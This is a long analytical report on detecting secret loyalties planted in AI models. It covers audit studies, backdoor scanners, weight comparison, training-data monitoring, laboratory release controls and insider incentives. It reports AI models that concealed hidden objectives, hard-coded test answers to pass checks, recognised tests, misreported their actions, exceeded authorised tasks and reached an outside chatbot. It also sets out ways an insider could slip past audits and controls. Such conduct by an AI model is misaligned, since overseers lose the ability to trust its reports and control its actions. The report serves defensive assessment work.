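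Benchmarks offer the least protection, because a model's behaviour can change drastically while its average score stays the same. A model with the port-tender loyalty would also pass most behavioural tests. How likely the other examinations are to reveal the loyalty depends on how much access the examiners have and how well they can guess what to look for.

### The auditing game of 2025

An alignment audit is a structured search for hidden goals or unwanted dispositions in a model. In the best-known trial of such audits, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it.

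The objective concerned reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about fictional flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on these documents. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits. That aim was closer to a broad loyalty than a fixed backdoor is, although it did not serve any particular person or group.

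Four teams had three days to investigate, without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour in conversation, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that a person can label. The training data still contained the documents about the fictional flaws, so a team that had found a clue elsewhere could search the data for the explanation. Lamerton and Roger, summarising the study, put the success rate of asking the model directly at zero under realistic conditions.

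A laboratory's own auditors could have the same access as the three winning teams, while most customers and many regulators have only the access of the fourth. But the game was easier than a real investigation in some ways. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, the training data was complete, and the objective affected ordinary requests, such as recipes. Four teams are also a very small sample. If teams like these succeeded only half the time, three or more out of four would still win in 31 per cent of such games.

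### Repeating the game with AI auditors

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

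| What the agent used, or which models it examined | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus results from Petri, a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus the most effective extra tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, averaged over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, averaged over tools | 22.2% |

The most effective tool had the model continue many different text fragments outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that needed only inputs and outputs. This doesn't contradict the 2025 game, because the teams with access to internals also had the training data, whereas the AI auditor did not.

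The easiest and hardest groups differed in difficulty because the researchers had used different methods to train the behaviours in and to teach the models to conceal them. In the hardest group, no extra tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation. An auditing method that works on one kind of tampered model therefore may not work on another.

In one of the 14 behaviours, which resembles a narrow loyalty, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in plain conversation, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic,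 so the agent learned whom to impersonate. An auditor may therefore be able to learn what triggers a narrow loyalty from the model itself, without guessing it in advance.

Finding a clue was often not enough to identify the hidden behavior. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. The auditing agent saw evidence of internal activity related to programming contests but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Someone auditing the port-tender model might likewise notice internal activity related to shipping and see nothing suspicious.

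These success rates could be too high or too low for a frontier model. They could be too high because the agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and was allowed ten guesses, which is generous. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than more diffuse ones. The set contained no clean models, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The rates could be too low because Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the models that a laboratory could now use as auditors, and because a laboratory can repeat an audit. If each attempt independently had a 22.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 72 per cent. But the attempts are not fully independent, because the agent almost always found some behaviours and almost never found others.

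### Audits of released models, and loyalty to named people

Developers publish the results of their own audits in system cards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists investigations of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), ability to sabotage, and awareness of being tested, among many other subjects. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 2,300 automated sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that model's card.

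Running 1,150 scenarios is a lot of testing for a broad loyalty but very little for a narrow one. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which a model is used, a loyalty that showed in one situation in 100 would almost certainly appear at least once. A loyalty that showed in one situation in 10,000 would have about an 11 per cent chance of appearing (1 − 0.9999¹¹⁵⁰). Even if it appeared, the auditor would still have to recognise it.

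Neither Anthropic's list for Opus 4.6 nor the findings in the Mythos summary include loyalty to a named person. The closest finding is about bias towards Anthropic and its models. The summary reports that this bias was at a new low in Mythos Preview, and that what remained was a reluctance to disparage the company. AuditBench includes a behaviour called "secret loyalty", but it is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and none of the 14 behaviours favours a named individual. An assessor should therefore ask a laboratory whether it has tested for loyalty to its own executives, to heads of state and to other plausible principals. One template for such a test is So and Imas's experiment, which changed whose bonus was at stake and kept the rest of the problem the same.

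The Mythos results are more encouraging about the chances of uncovering a secret loyalty. *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes a test in which an investigator tries to extract a secret from the model. After 100 turns of questioning, Mythos Preview had kept its secret only about 15 per cent of the time. The earlier Opus 4.6 kept its secret most often, so a more capable model isn't always better at concealment. But the investigator knows there is a secret to look for. The summary also reports that Mythos Preview showed signs of recognising tests about 30 per cent more often than Opus 4.6, which would make a loyalty easier to hide.

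An audit's reliability also depends on who conducts it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that most of the testing in that model's card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days. Too little time weakens any audit, but using one model family to examine itself adds a danger specific to secret loyalties, because an auditing model with such a loyalty might pass another model that shared it.

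### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the company did not name.

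The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up an important launch because of test results, so an insider can't count on commercial pressure to get a suspicious model released. Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence, but it bears mostly on broad loyalties. Astra's faults appeared in routine work often enough to show up in comparisons with the previous model. If Astra had behaved well on everything except port tenders, the same evaluations would probably have found it an improvement. The managers who stopped the launch also wanted to know about the fault, whereas an executive who had ordered a loyalty would have reason to explain the results away.

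### Scanning for backdoors

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that searches a model for backdoors even when the trigger and the planted behaviour are unknown. It relies on a finding reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) that backdoored models memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor and often reproduce them when given certain prompts. The scanner collects hundreds of these outputs, picks out recurring pieces of text, and puts each piece in front of ordinary questions. If the text is the trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the question, and the model's answers become unusually predictable.

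The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and five of six that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13 (0.8¹³). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

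Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model through an online service can't use it. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and it may miss other types of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it only as one part of a wider defence.

A secret loyalty falls largely outside those limits. A narrow loyalty may be triggered by a conversation's topic rather than a particular phrase, and a broad one has no trigger at all. The finding about memorisation could still help. If models also tend to reproduce the examples that taught them a loyalty, an auditor could read those examples without searching for a trigger. The AuditBench model that invented users from Anthropic gives this idea some support, but nobody has shown that this method works on a loyalty in a frontier model.

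### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

Microsoft returned to the subject in November 2026, after its researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. Standard safety tests missed it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the company advises comparing every saved copy of a model with the version it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the suspicious edits, but reliable detection required the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

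Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). He also pointed out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who had prepared for it.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that a loyalty planted through training would change many weights, as every legitimate update does. The comparison can expose a crude edit of the kind Microsoft studied because that edit makes large changes in only a few places. With a trained loyalty, the auditor would have to work out what the widespread changes meant. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one promising approach, in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after further training. It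 inferred the subject of that training much better than agents that could only ask questions. If an update was supposed to improve the model's mathematics but the agent inferred that the training concerned a politician, the laboratory would know what to investigate.

A trusted copy is also reliable only if its history is known. In a joint paper on models whose weights anyone can download, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to establish where a model came from before testing its behaviour, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports. They recommend cryptographic signatures, which confirm that a file is the one its developer published. Signatures protect customers from later tampering, but not from an insider at the developer, whose altered model would carry a genuine signature.

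### Reading the training data

An examiner who reads the training data can look for a secret loyalty without recreating the circumstances in which it shows. Outside testers mostly missed the narrow loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's small models, but an AI monitor that read the training data found planted examples. An examiner could also learn from a single example whom the model is loyal to and when it is supposed to help them.

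The monitor doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insider has planted 1,000 examples in a dataset of 10 million, and that the monitor flags 60 per cent of the planted examples and 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 600 planted examples and about 10,000 others. Fewer than 6 per cent of the flagged examples would be planted, but a person who read 50 of them at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one planted example. If they read 50 random examples from the whole dataset instead, the chance would be 0.5 per cent.

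A reviewer of the training records could miss the planted examples for two reasons. The examples might look harmless, as they did to the AI judge in the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Or they might be missing from the records because the insider trained the model on data he never logged. Solving the second problem requires a tamper-proof record of everything the model learned from.

Laboratories already do some monitoring of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring training data and another on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking, the company's monitoring of reinforcement learning. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the red-teaming had covered only one key component, so it does not show how well the full system would work against an attacker.

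### Davidson's three levels of protection

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Davidson sorted laboratories into three levels, Plan A, Plan B and Plan C, according to how well their security supports their examiners.

| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone replacing the model or its prompt | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
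| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C, where an insider could avoid the audit by substituting another model afterwards. He expected Plan B to be insufficient in the end, because auditors would have to find a loyalty without knowing what the model had been trained on. He was more hopeful about Plan A. He thought AI would probably have made the necessary records much easier to build by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, and that a laboratory was more likely than not to have them.

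In the same note he wrote that black-box audits, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, "could probably catch a secret loyalty" at the time. He was mainly concerned with loyalties that could lead to catastrophe, which would have to influence much of what a model did. The results that Lamerton and Roger published four months later seem to contradict him, but their small models almost never had occasion to show their loyalty. Mythos Preview's difficulty keeping a secret under questioning fits Davidson's view.

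His remark is still weak support for confidence in December 2026. He made it in passing, in a note he described as rough, and warned that it could stop being true as models got better at hiding things. It is most persuasive for a clumsy loyalty that is always active, while later evidence weighs against it for a narrow one.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty should be easier to defend against than an accidental hidden goal. Three of his reasons concern detection.

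Few people are plausible principals, meaning those a model might secretly serve. One estimate puts the number of high-priority candidates at about 25, mainly senior officials of powerful states and the leaders of AI companies, and gives the 500 to 2,000 technical insiders a low priority.

Even with a short list of possible principals, an auditor would have to consider many circumstances in which a model might help them. Lamerton and Roger calculate that the auditor has to test every combination of principal and circumstance, and they consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately long list. With 25 principals, 200 kinds of situation and 20 conversations for each combination, an audit would need 100,000 conversations, more than 40 times the number of sessions in the Mythos audit. A large laboratory could probably afford that, but 2,000 principals would require 8 million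 conversations. The tests could also raise false alarms. If the test for each of 25 principals had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there would be a 72 per cent chance of at least one in a clean model. Comparing each principal with similar people who are not under suspicion would remove some of these. Testing a list of principals suits the loyalties that matter most for a coup, because their principals are prominent. It would not detect a loyalty to the shipping firm, because no auditor would think to list it.

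Banerjee's next reason is that defenders can reproduce the attack. If a procedure exists for planting a loyalty, a laboratory with equal skill and computing power can use it on a test model, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces elsewhere. The insider will usually want to check that the loyalty works, so some way of detecting it must exist. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since he says only that such a method is possible. AuditBench suggests why it may be hard to rely on. Its models came from a few known training procedures, yet auditing tools that worked well on some were useless on others. The insider can also check for the loyalty more easily than an auditor can, because he already knows whom the model should favour and when. Laboratories should still reproduce the attack, because unless they measure how often their audits succeed, nobody can say how much confidence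 a clean audit justifies.

A government could also give the same work to models from rival companies, which are unlikely to share a loyalty, and investigate where they differ. How well this works depends on how often the loyalty affects a model's choices. Suppose a port authority has 100 tenders in which the shipping firm and one competitor are evenly matched. Models without the loyalty would each choose the firm about 50 times, give or take five, so a model with it that chose the firm 70 times would stand out. With only ten such tenders, choosing the firm seven times would look like chance.

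This check works best for a large customer that keeps records of many similar decisions, but few customers pay three companies to do the same job. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will get so far ahead that rivals' models can't check its work.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

No examination is perfect, so an assessor needs to know how far a result should change their mind. Suppose that one model in 1,000 contains a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches 75 per cent of those models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the audit would catch 75 of the 100 with a secret loyalty and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones.

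| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal models | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,070 | 94,930 | 100,000 |

Only 75 of the 5,070 alarms are genuine, so the chance that a model with an alarm is loyal is

75 ÷ 5,070 ≈ 1.5%

Of the 94,930 models that pass, 25 have a secret loyalty, or about one in 3,800. A model that passes is nearly four times less likely to have a secret loyalty than before the test, and one that sets off an alarm is about 15 times more likely, but in both cases the model is probably clean.

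If a laboratory stopped a release after every alarm, the model would nearly always be clean, and managers would soon learn to ignore the auditors. The sensible response to an alarm is to examine the model again in a different way, such as by searching the training data. If each further test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the probability of a secret loyalty from 1.5 to about 18 per cent, and a third would raise it to 77 per cent.

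The assessor's initial estimate matters as much as the quality of the audit. If a colleague had reported that an engineer was training on unexplained data, the assessor might start with a 10 per cent chance that the model has a secret loyalty. A single alarm would then raise that chance to 62.5 per cent, and a pass would lower it only to about 3 per cent.

If an insider has tried to plant a loyalty and it has survived training, it has a 25 per cent chance of passing the audit. That figure, rather than the one in 3,800 from the same example, belongs in the inspection step of the formula for a successful attempt. The one in 3,800 is low mainly because so few models were loyal to begin with.

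### When the insider knows the tests

The 75 per cent catch rate in this example assumes that the insider hasn't prepared for the audit. An outside attacker may be unable to prepare, but a post-training lead might be able to run the laboratory's tests himself. If he can prepare the model for them, the catch rate falls while the false-alarm rate stays the same.

| Loyal models caught | Chance of a loyalty after an alarm | Chance of a loyalty after a pass |
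|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5% | 1 in 3,800 |
| 40% | 0.8% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1 in 1,060 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row the audit is worthless, because a model with a secret loyalty is no more likely to set off an alarm than a clean one. The audit's published results would not reveal the decline, because the laboratory would run the same number of tests and get almost the same number of alarms.

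The insider wouldn't need to understand the tests. If each version of his model had an independent 25 per cent chance of passing, trying five would give him a 76 per cent chance that at least one passed. But each version would take computing time and leave entries in the logs, so an alert colleague might ask why he kept training and auditing a model that no project had requested.

Davidson proposes keeping the tests from the people who train the models, which would stop an insider from rehearsing against those tests. He also wants researchers to study what happens when auditors choose their methods after the insider has finished. Suppose an insider has prepared so well that the tests he knows about catch nothing, but a separate group holds tests that catch half of all secretly loyal models. The insider would then have a 50 per cent chance of passing and no opportunity to rehearse. A chief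 executive could undo this by demanding to see the secret tests, unless the people who hold them work outside the company or answer to someone he doesn't control.

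## Whether the altered model would be deployed and an insider would take the risk

Even if an altered model passes every test, the insider has changed only one set of weights. A laboratory keeps many versions of its models, and researchers may use most of them for only a few days. The loyalty helps its principal only if staff or customers come to rely on the altered version, keep using it through later updates, and use it for work that affects the principal's interests.

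### From an altered copy to the main model

In October 2025 Banerjee argued that the insider's biggest obstacle would be getting the altered model adopted as the company's main model, which would be much harder than training it. He thought an insider could plausibly manage the training, even if a sophisticated loyalty took a hundred times as much data and computing power as a simple backdoor. But he expected every way of getting the model adopted to carry a high risk of being caught. A laboratory is unlikely to change its main model without broad agreement that the new one is better, so the insider would also need to make a real technical advance.

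This argument is strongest for a junior engineer working on a private copy. A post-training lead helps make the official model, so he could alter it directly without having to get a rival version adopted. But more people might see what he did, because many people work on the official model. Banerjee wanted laboratories to combine several teams' work in each main model, and to have alignment, security and product staff approve the result separately.

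In his note for Forethought, Davidson reasoned that if a company can't reliably stop someone replacing a model after it passes its audit, replacement is probably the easiest route to a secretly loyal AI, because the new model is never audited. An insider with a 30 per cent chance of making the replacement unnoticed has at least a 30 per cent chance of getting a loyal model into use, however good the audit is. Davidson considers this situation very risky but would give it only about 5 per cent of new research effort, because fixing it takes better security rather than better auditing methods.

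Banerjee thought such a replacement would be difficult, while Davidson suspected that frontier companies did not reliably prevent it. Both were guessing about the companies' internal security. There is less disagreement about the remedy. Besides approval by more than one person, Banerjee and Aarne want someone independent to confirm periodically that the model in service is the one the company approved. This comparison is simple because a finished model's weights are fixed. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no stable copy to compare them with.

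Whether an altered model would be deployed also depends on how the company checks updates. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company decides at least every six months whether to revise the safety report on its most capable models. It considers a revision unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. An update that planted a loyalty without materially changing the model's capabilities could meet that condition. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but it does not promise to.

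A loyal model could be valuable to its principal before any customer uses it. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its internal code, and laboratories increasingly use unreleased models to develop and monitor the next ones. Far fewer people use an unreleased model than a public one, so fewer could notice odd behaviour. The most important approval may therefore be the one for internal use, which usually attracts less attention than a public launch.

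### What the release controls cover

OpenAI requires one safety review before staff use a model and another before release. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it has also monitored its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that when staff use a model before release, they can connect it to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

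According to its governance framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses multi-person approval. It also screens employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity. Before deployment, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and what might later invalidate that judgement. These measures would make an insider's work harder, and the logs could help investigators afterwards. But OpenAI's list of security measures, which it describes as incomplete, does not mention checking that the deployed weights are the ones it tested.

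Reviewers could also follow the framework exactly without checking whether a model has a secret loyalty. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which OpenAI defines as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A secretly loyal model might remain under one person's control, so it would not fit neatly into the loss-of-control category. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations against democratic processes, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

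In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID number, and the software running the models checks whether the job may continue before producing any output. Jobs in which models act as agents must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe. If the central system fails, the models stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that generates model output, including data processing.

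This gives the laboratory a register of research jobs, and an unexplained entry could lead a colleague to an insider. The register is much less useful against an insider whose project is already approved. The system also acts only after a monitor or a person flags a problem, and a narrow loyalty might never be flagged.

An incident two months earlier shows that a control can fail even when the alarm works. OpenAI's monitoring detected that a research model had found a way to reach an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the job didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If a secret loyalty were suspected, the evidence would probably be more ambiguous, and the delay could be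 longer.

Some of the documentation is also unfinished. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework for them. Anthropic can change its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and has removed parts of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the arrangement rests mainly on trust because the company can change that policy at any time.

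### Whether the controls bind executives

A rule that stops an engineer may not stop a company leader who employs the people enforcing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, so they could overrule its advice against a release. A board committee oversaw those decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, so this arrangement may not last.

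The board committee is a stronger check. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI made it independent and gave it the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. But the committee would have to learn of the problem, probably from people who report to the executives. Its power to delay a release also wouldn't help if someone replaced the model after it was released.

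An executive might prefer to weaken the rules. At OpenAI, executives are among those who can propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department oversees the process. The company must present material changes to the board committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. These requirements would expose an executive who formally abolished a safeguard, but not one who quietly obtained an exception, and the framework doesn't specify who can grant one.

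Outside assessors could find out whether such exceptions occur. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November gives them less access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four chosen organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

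Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. They will have access to relevant training data and records of interventions in training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest is a follow-up planned for early 2027, in which another assessor, Transluce, would learn how test results inform release decisions.

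Like OpenAI, other companies leave this open. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies' published policies, describes their accountability provisions as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. An assessor can therefore establish from public documents that a laboratory has release controls, but not that its chief executive cannot waive them.

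### The risk of later exposure

An insider who gets past every control could still be exposed years later if someone examines the stored weights with better tests, as Davidson pointed out on AXRP. The table shows how a small annual chance of exposure adds up if it stays constant, though better tests would increase that chance.

| Chance of exposure each year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
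|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

If the laboratory discovered the secret loyalty, it would dismiss the insider, re-examine whatever he had worked on and look for the same loyalty in related models. He would be unlikely to get another chance, and he might go to prison.

Whether this deters him depends on what he hopes to gain. Suppose he gives himself a 10 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of being caught. The attempt is worthwhile on average only if

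0.1 × gain > 0.4 × loss

so the gain has to be more than four times the loss. An engineer with a good salary and some shares in a shipping firm would be foolish to try. A leader who hopes to control a country might decide that the gain is large enough, especially as success could put him beyond the reach of prosecutors. He also needs the secret to last only until he has power. At 5 per cent a year, he faces a 10 per cent chance of exposure over two years, against 40 per cent for someone whose secret has to last ten.

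Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt this kind of tampering. They think legal consequences deter some people, but access and knowledge make success more feasible for a motivated insider. They consider foreign states more likely to act, and an insider recruited by one might also hope for its protection.

Later exposure threatens an insider only if the evidence survives. Banerjee proposed that companies never delete the weights of retired models, so that future auditors can test them. An executive who controls the archive could still prevent those tests. The deterrent would be stronger if someone outside the executive's control held a copy of the weights and the training records.

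### Whether a leader would trust the model

A leader might also fear the model itself. On AXRP, Filan imagined the head of an AI company who is 95 per cent confident that his secretly loyal model has no hidden aims of its own. Filan said that such people already seem to live comfortably, and that staging a coup with a one-in-twenty chance of hastening a disaster is a very bad bet.

Davidson replied that the leader should consider how much the plan adds to a risk he has already accepted. A company that releases a very capable model has accepted some chance, perhaps 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, that the model is deceiving it. Training the model to serve the leader secretly would teach it ways to deceive, but Davidson saw no reason why it would give the model different aims. He also expected planted loyalties to become feasible before models could deceive their makers unaided. A planted loyalty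 can draw on a long research effort, whereas a model with its own hidden aims has to work out alone how to pass tests it has never seen.

Davidson conceded that a plotter would have to deploy the model more aggressively, which would make any hidden aims more dangerous. But he expected companies to deploy their models widely anyway, and Filan agreed that a plotter deploying 20 per cent more might not change the danger much.

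The experiments on emergent misalignment weaken Davidson's reply because they give a leader reason to doubt that a model can be trained to deceive without changing its aims. Davidson's argument also depends on the company having better tests than outsiders do, and a lone engineer would have to trust his model on far less evidence. The trust problem is therefore another reason to doubt that a junior insider would make the attempt.

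### Why an insider might wait

Banerjee argued in 2025 that a loyalty planted in Claude Opus 4, then a recent model, would have gained its principal almost nothing. The model was not capable enough to advance anyone's interests much or to hide what it was doing. Users would probably have noticed, and the resulting scandal would have hurt the principal.

An insider who acts early must also plant the loyalty again in each new generation if the model can't pass it on. With a 20 per cent chance of being caught each time, he would have a 49 per cent chance of being caught by the third generation (1 − 0.8³). Someone who waited for that generation would run the 20 per cent risk once and end up with a more useful model. A patient insider should therefore wait until models are powerful enough to justify the danger. Davidson similarly thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI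 matches human experts at AI research.

However, the insider also has reasons not to wait. He may change jobs or lose his access, and the laboratory may build the tamper-proof records that Davidson expects. He would also learn from an early attempt whether his method works. If companies start updating one model continuously instead of replacing it, a loyalty planted while the model was weak could still be there when it became strong.

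The timing argument makes the lack of confirmed cases even less reassuring. If the most dangerous insiders have been waiting until a secret loyalty is worth having, their inactivity so far is weak evidence of what they will do then.

### Modest aims that pay sooner

An insider who only wants to favour a company or a politician has less reason to wait for more capable models. Current models already compare bids, summarise news and draft advice, so a slight bias could be useful now. The bias would not have to survive several generations of models or end up in a model used by an army.

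Banerjee and Aarne doubt that money would be enough of a motive. They discuss a model that makes investors too optimistic about certain shares, and point out that its effect on trades would be unpredictable, that regulators watch for unusual dealing, and that simpler financial crimes take less effort. The engineer with the shipping shares would also gain little. Suppose the firm competes for 20 contracts a year, each worth $1 million in profit, and the loyalty wins it two that it would have lost. The firm gains $2 million, but if the engineer owns 0.1 per cent of it, his share is only $2,000. The firm could pay him far more, but then someone there would know the secret.

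These doubts apply less to political motives, because a supporter may want to help a politician without expecting payment and doesn't have to time a trade. Someone as eager to help as the xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt, but with access to training data, might try to plant a narrow loyalty long before a coup was possible. Modest attempts are therefore likely to be more common than ambitious ones, and a modest attempt is not evidence that a coup is near.

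### Many separate military systems

A principal who wants to use force faces another set of approvals. Davidson pictures an automated force containing hundreds of different AI systems, and each design might face its own review. Even if every copy of a company's main model were loyal to the principal, that loyalty would still have to affect enough of these specialised systems.

He might not need all of them, since Davidson thought that 10 per cent of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. Suppose an army has 100 systems of equal importance, and each review has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding any tampering. If the loyal model compromised all 100, the chance of at least one discovery would be over 99 per cent. If it compromised only ten, the chance would be 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But those ten would have to be suited to the task. Mine-hunting boats, for example, would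 be little use for surrounding a parliament. A single discovery could also lead the army to inspect everything the same supplier had helped to design.

The calculation assumes that the reviews are independent. If contractors used the loyal model both to produce the designs and to check them, all 100 reviews would share one weakness, and having many systems would offer much less protection.

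## How automated AI research and concentrated control change the answer

A laboratory that uses one family of models both to build its next model and to check the work has the same weakness as those contractors. The sceptics assume that people do most of the building and checking. That would no longer be true with automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the designing, training and testing of new ones. How much easier this would make it to plant a secret loyalty depends on who can give those systems orders and who can see the orders afterwards.

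### Where automation stands in late 2026

AI already writes most of the code at some leading laboratories. Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic, and the typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code to the shared software each quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) reports that an AI agent working through Slack makes 65 per cent of that team's product engineering changes. At OpenAI, the share of computing power used to write internal code grew a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer.

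Large teams of agents can also finish long projects with little human help. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) presented a computer-checked proof that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof two months later in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project. A computer could check every step of their work, but nobody has a comparable way to check that a model has acquired exactly the loyalty an insider intended.

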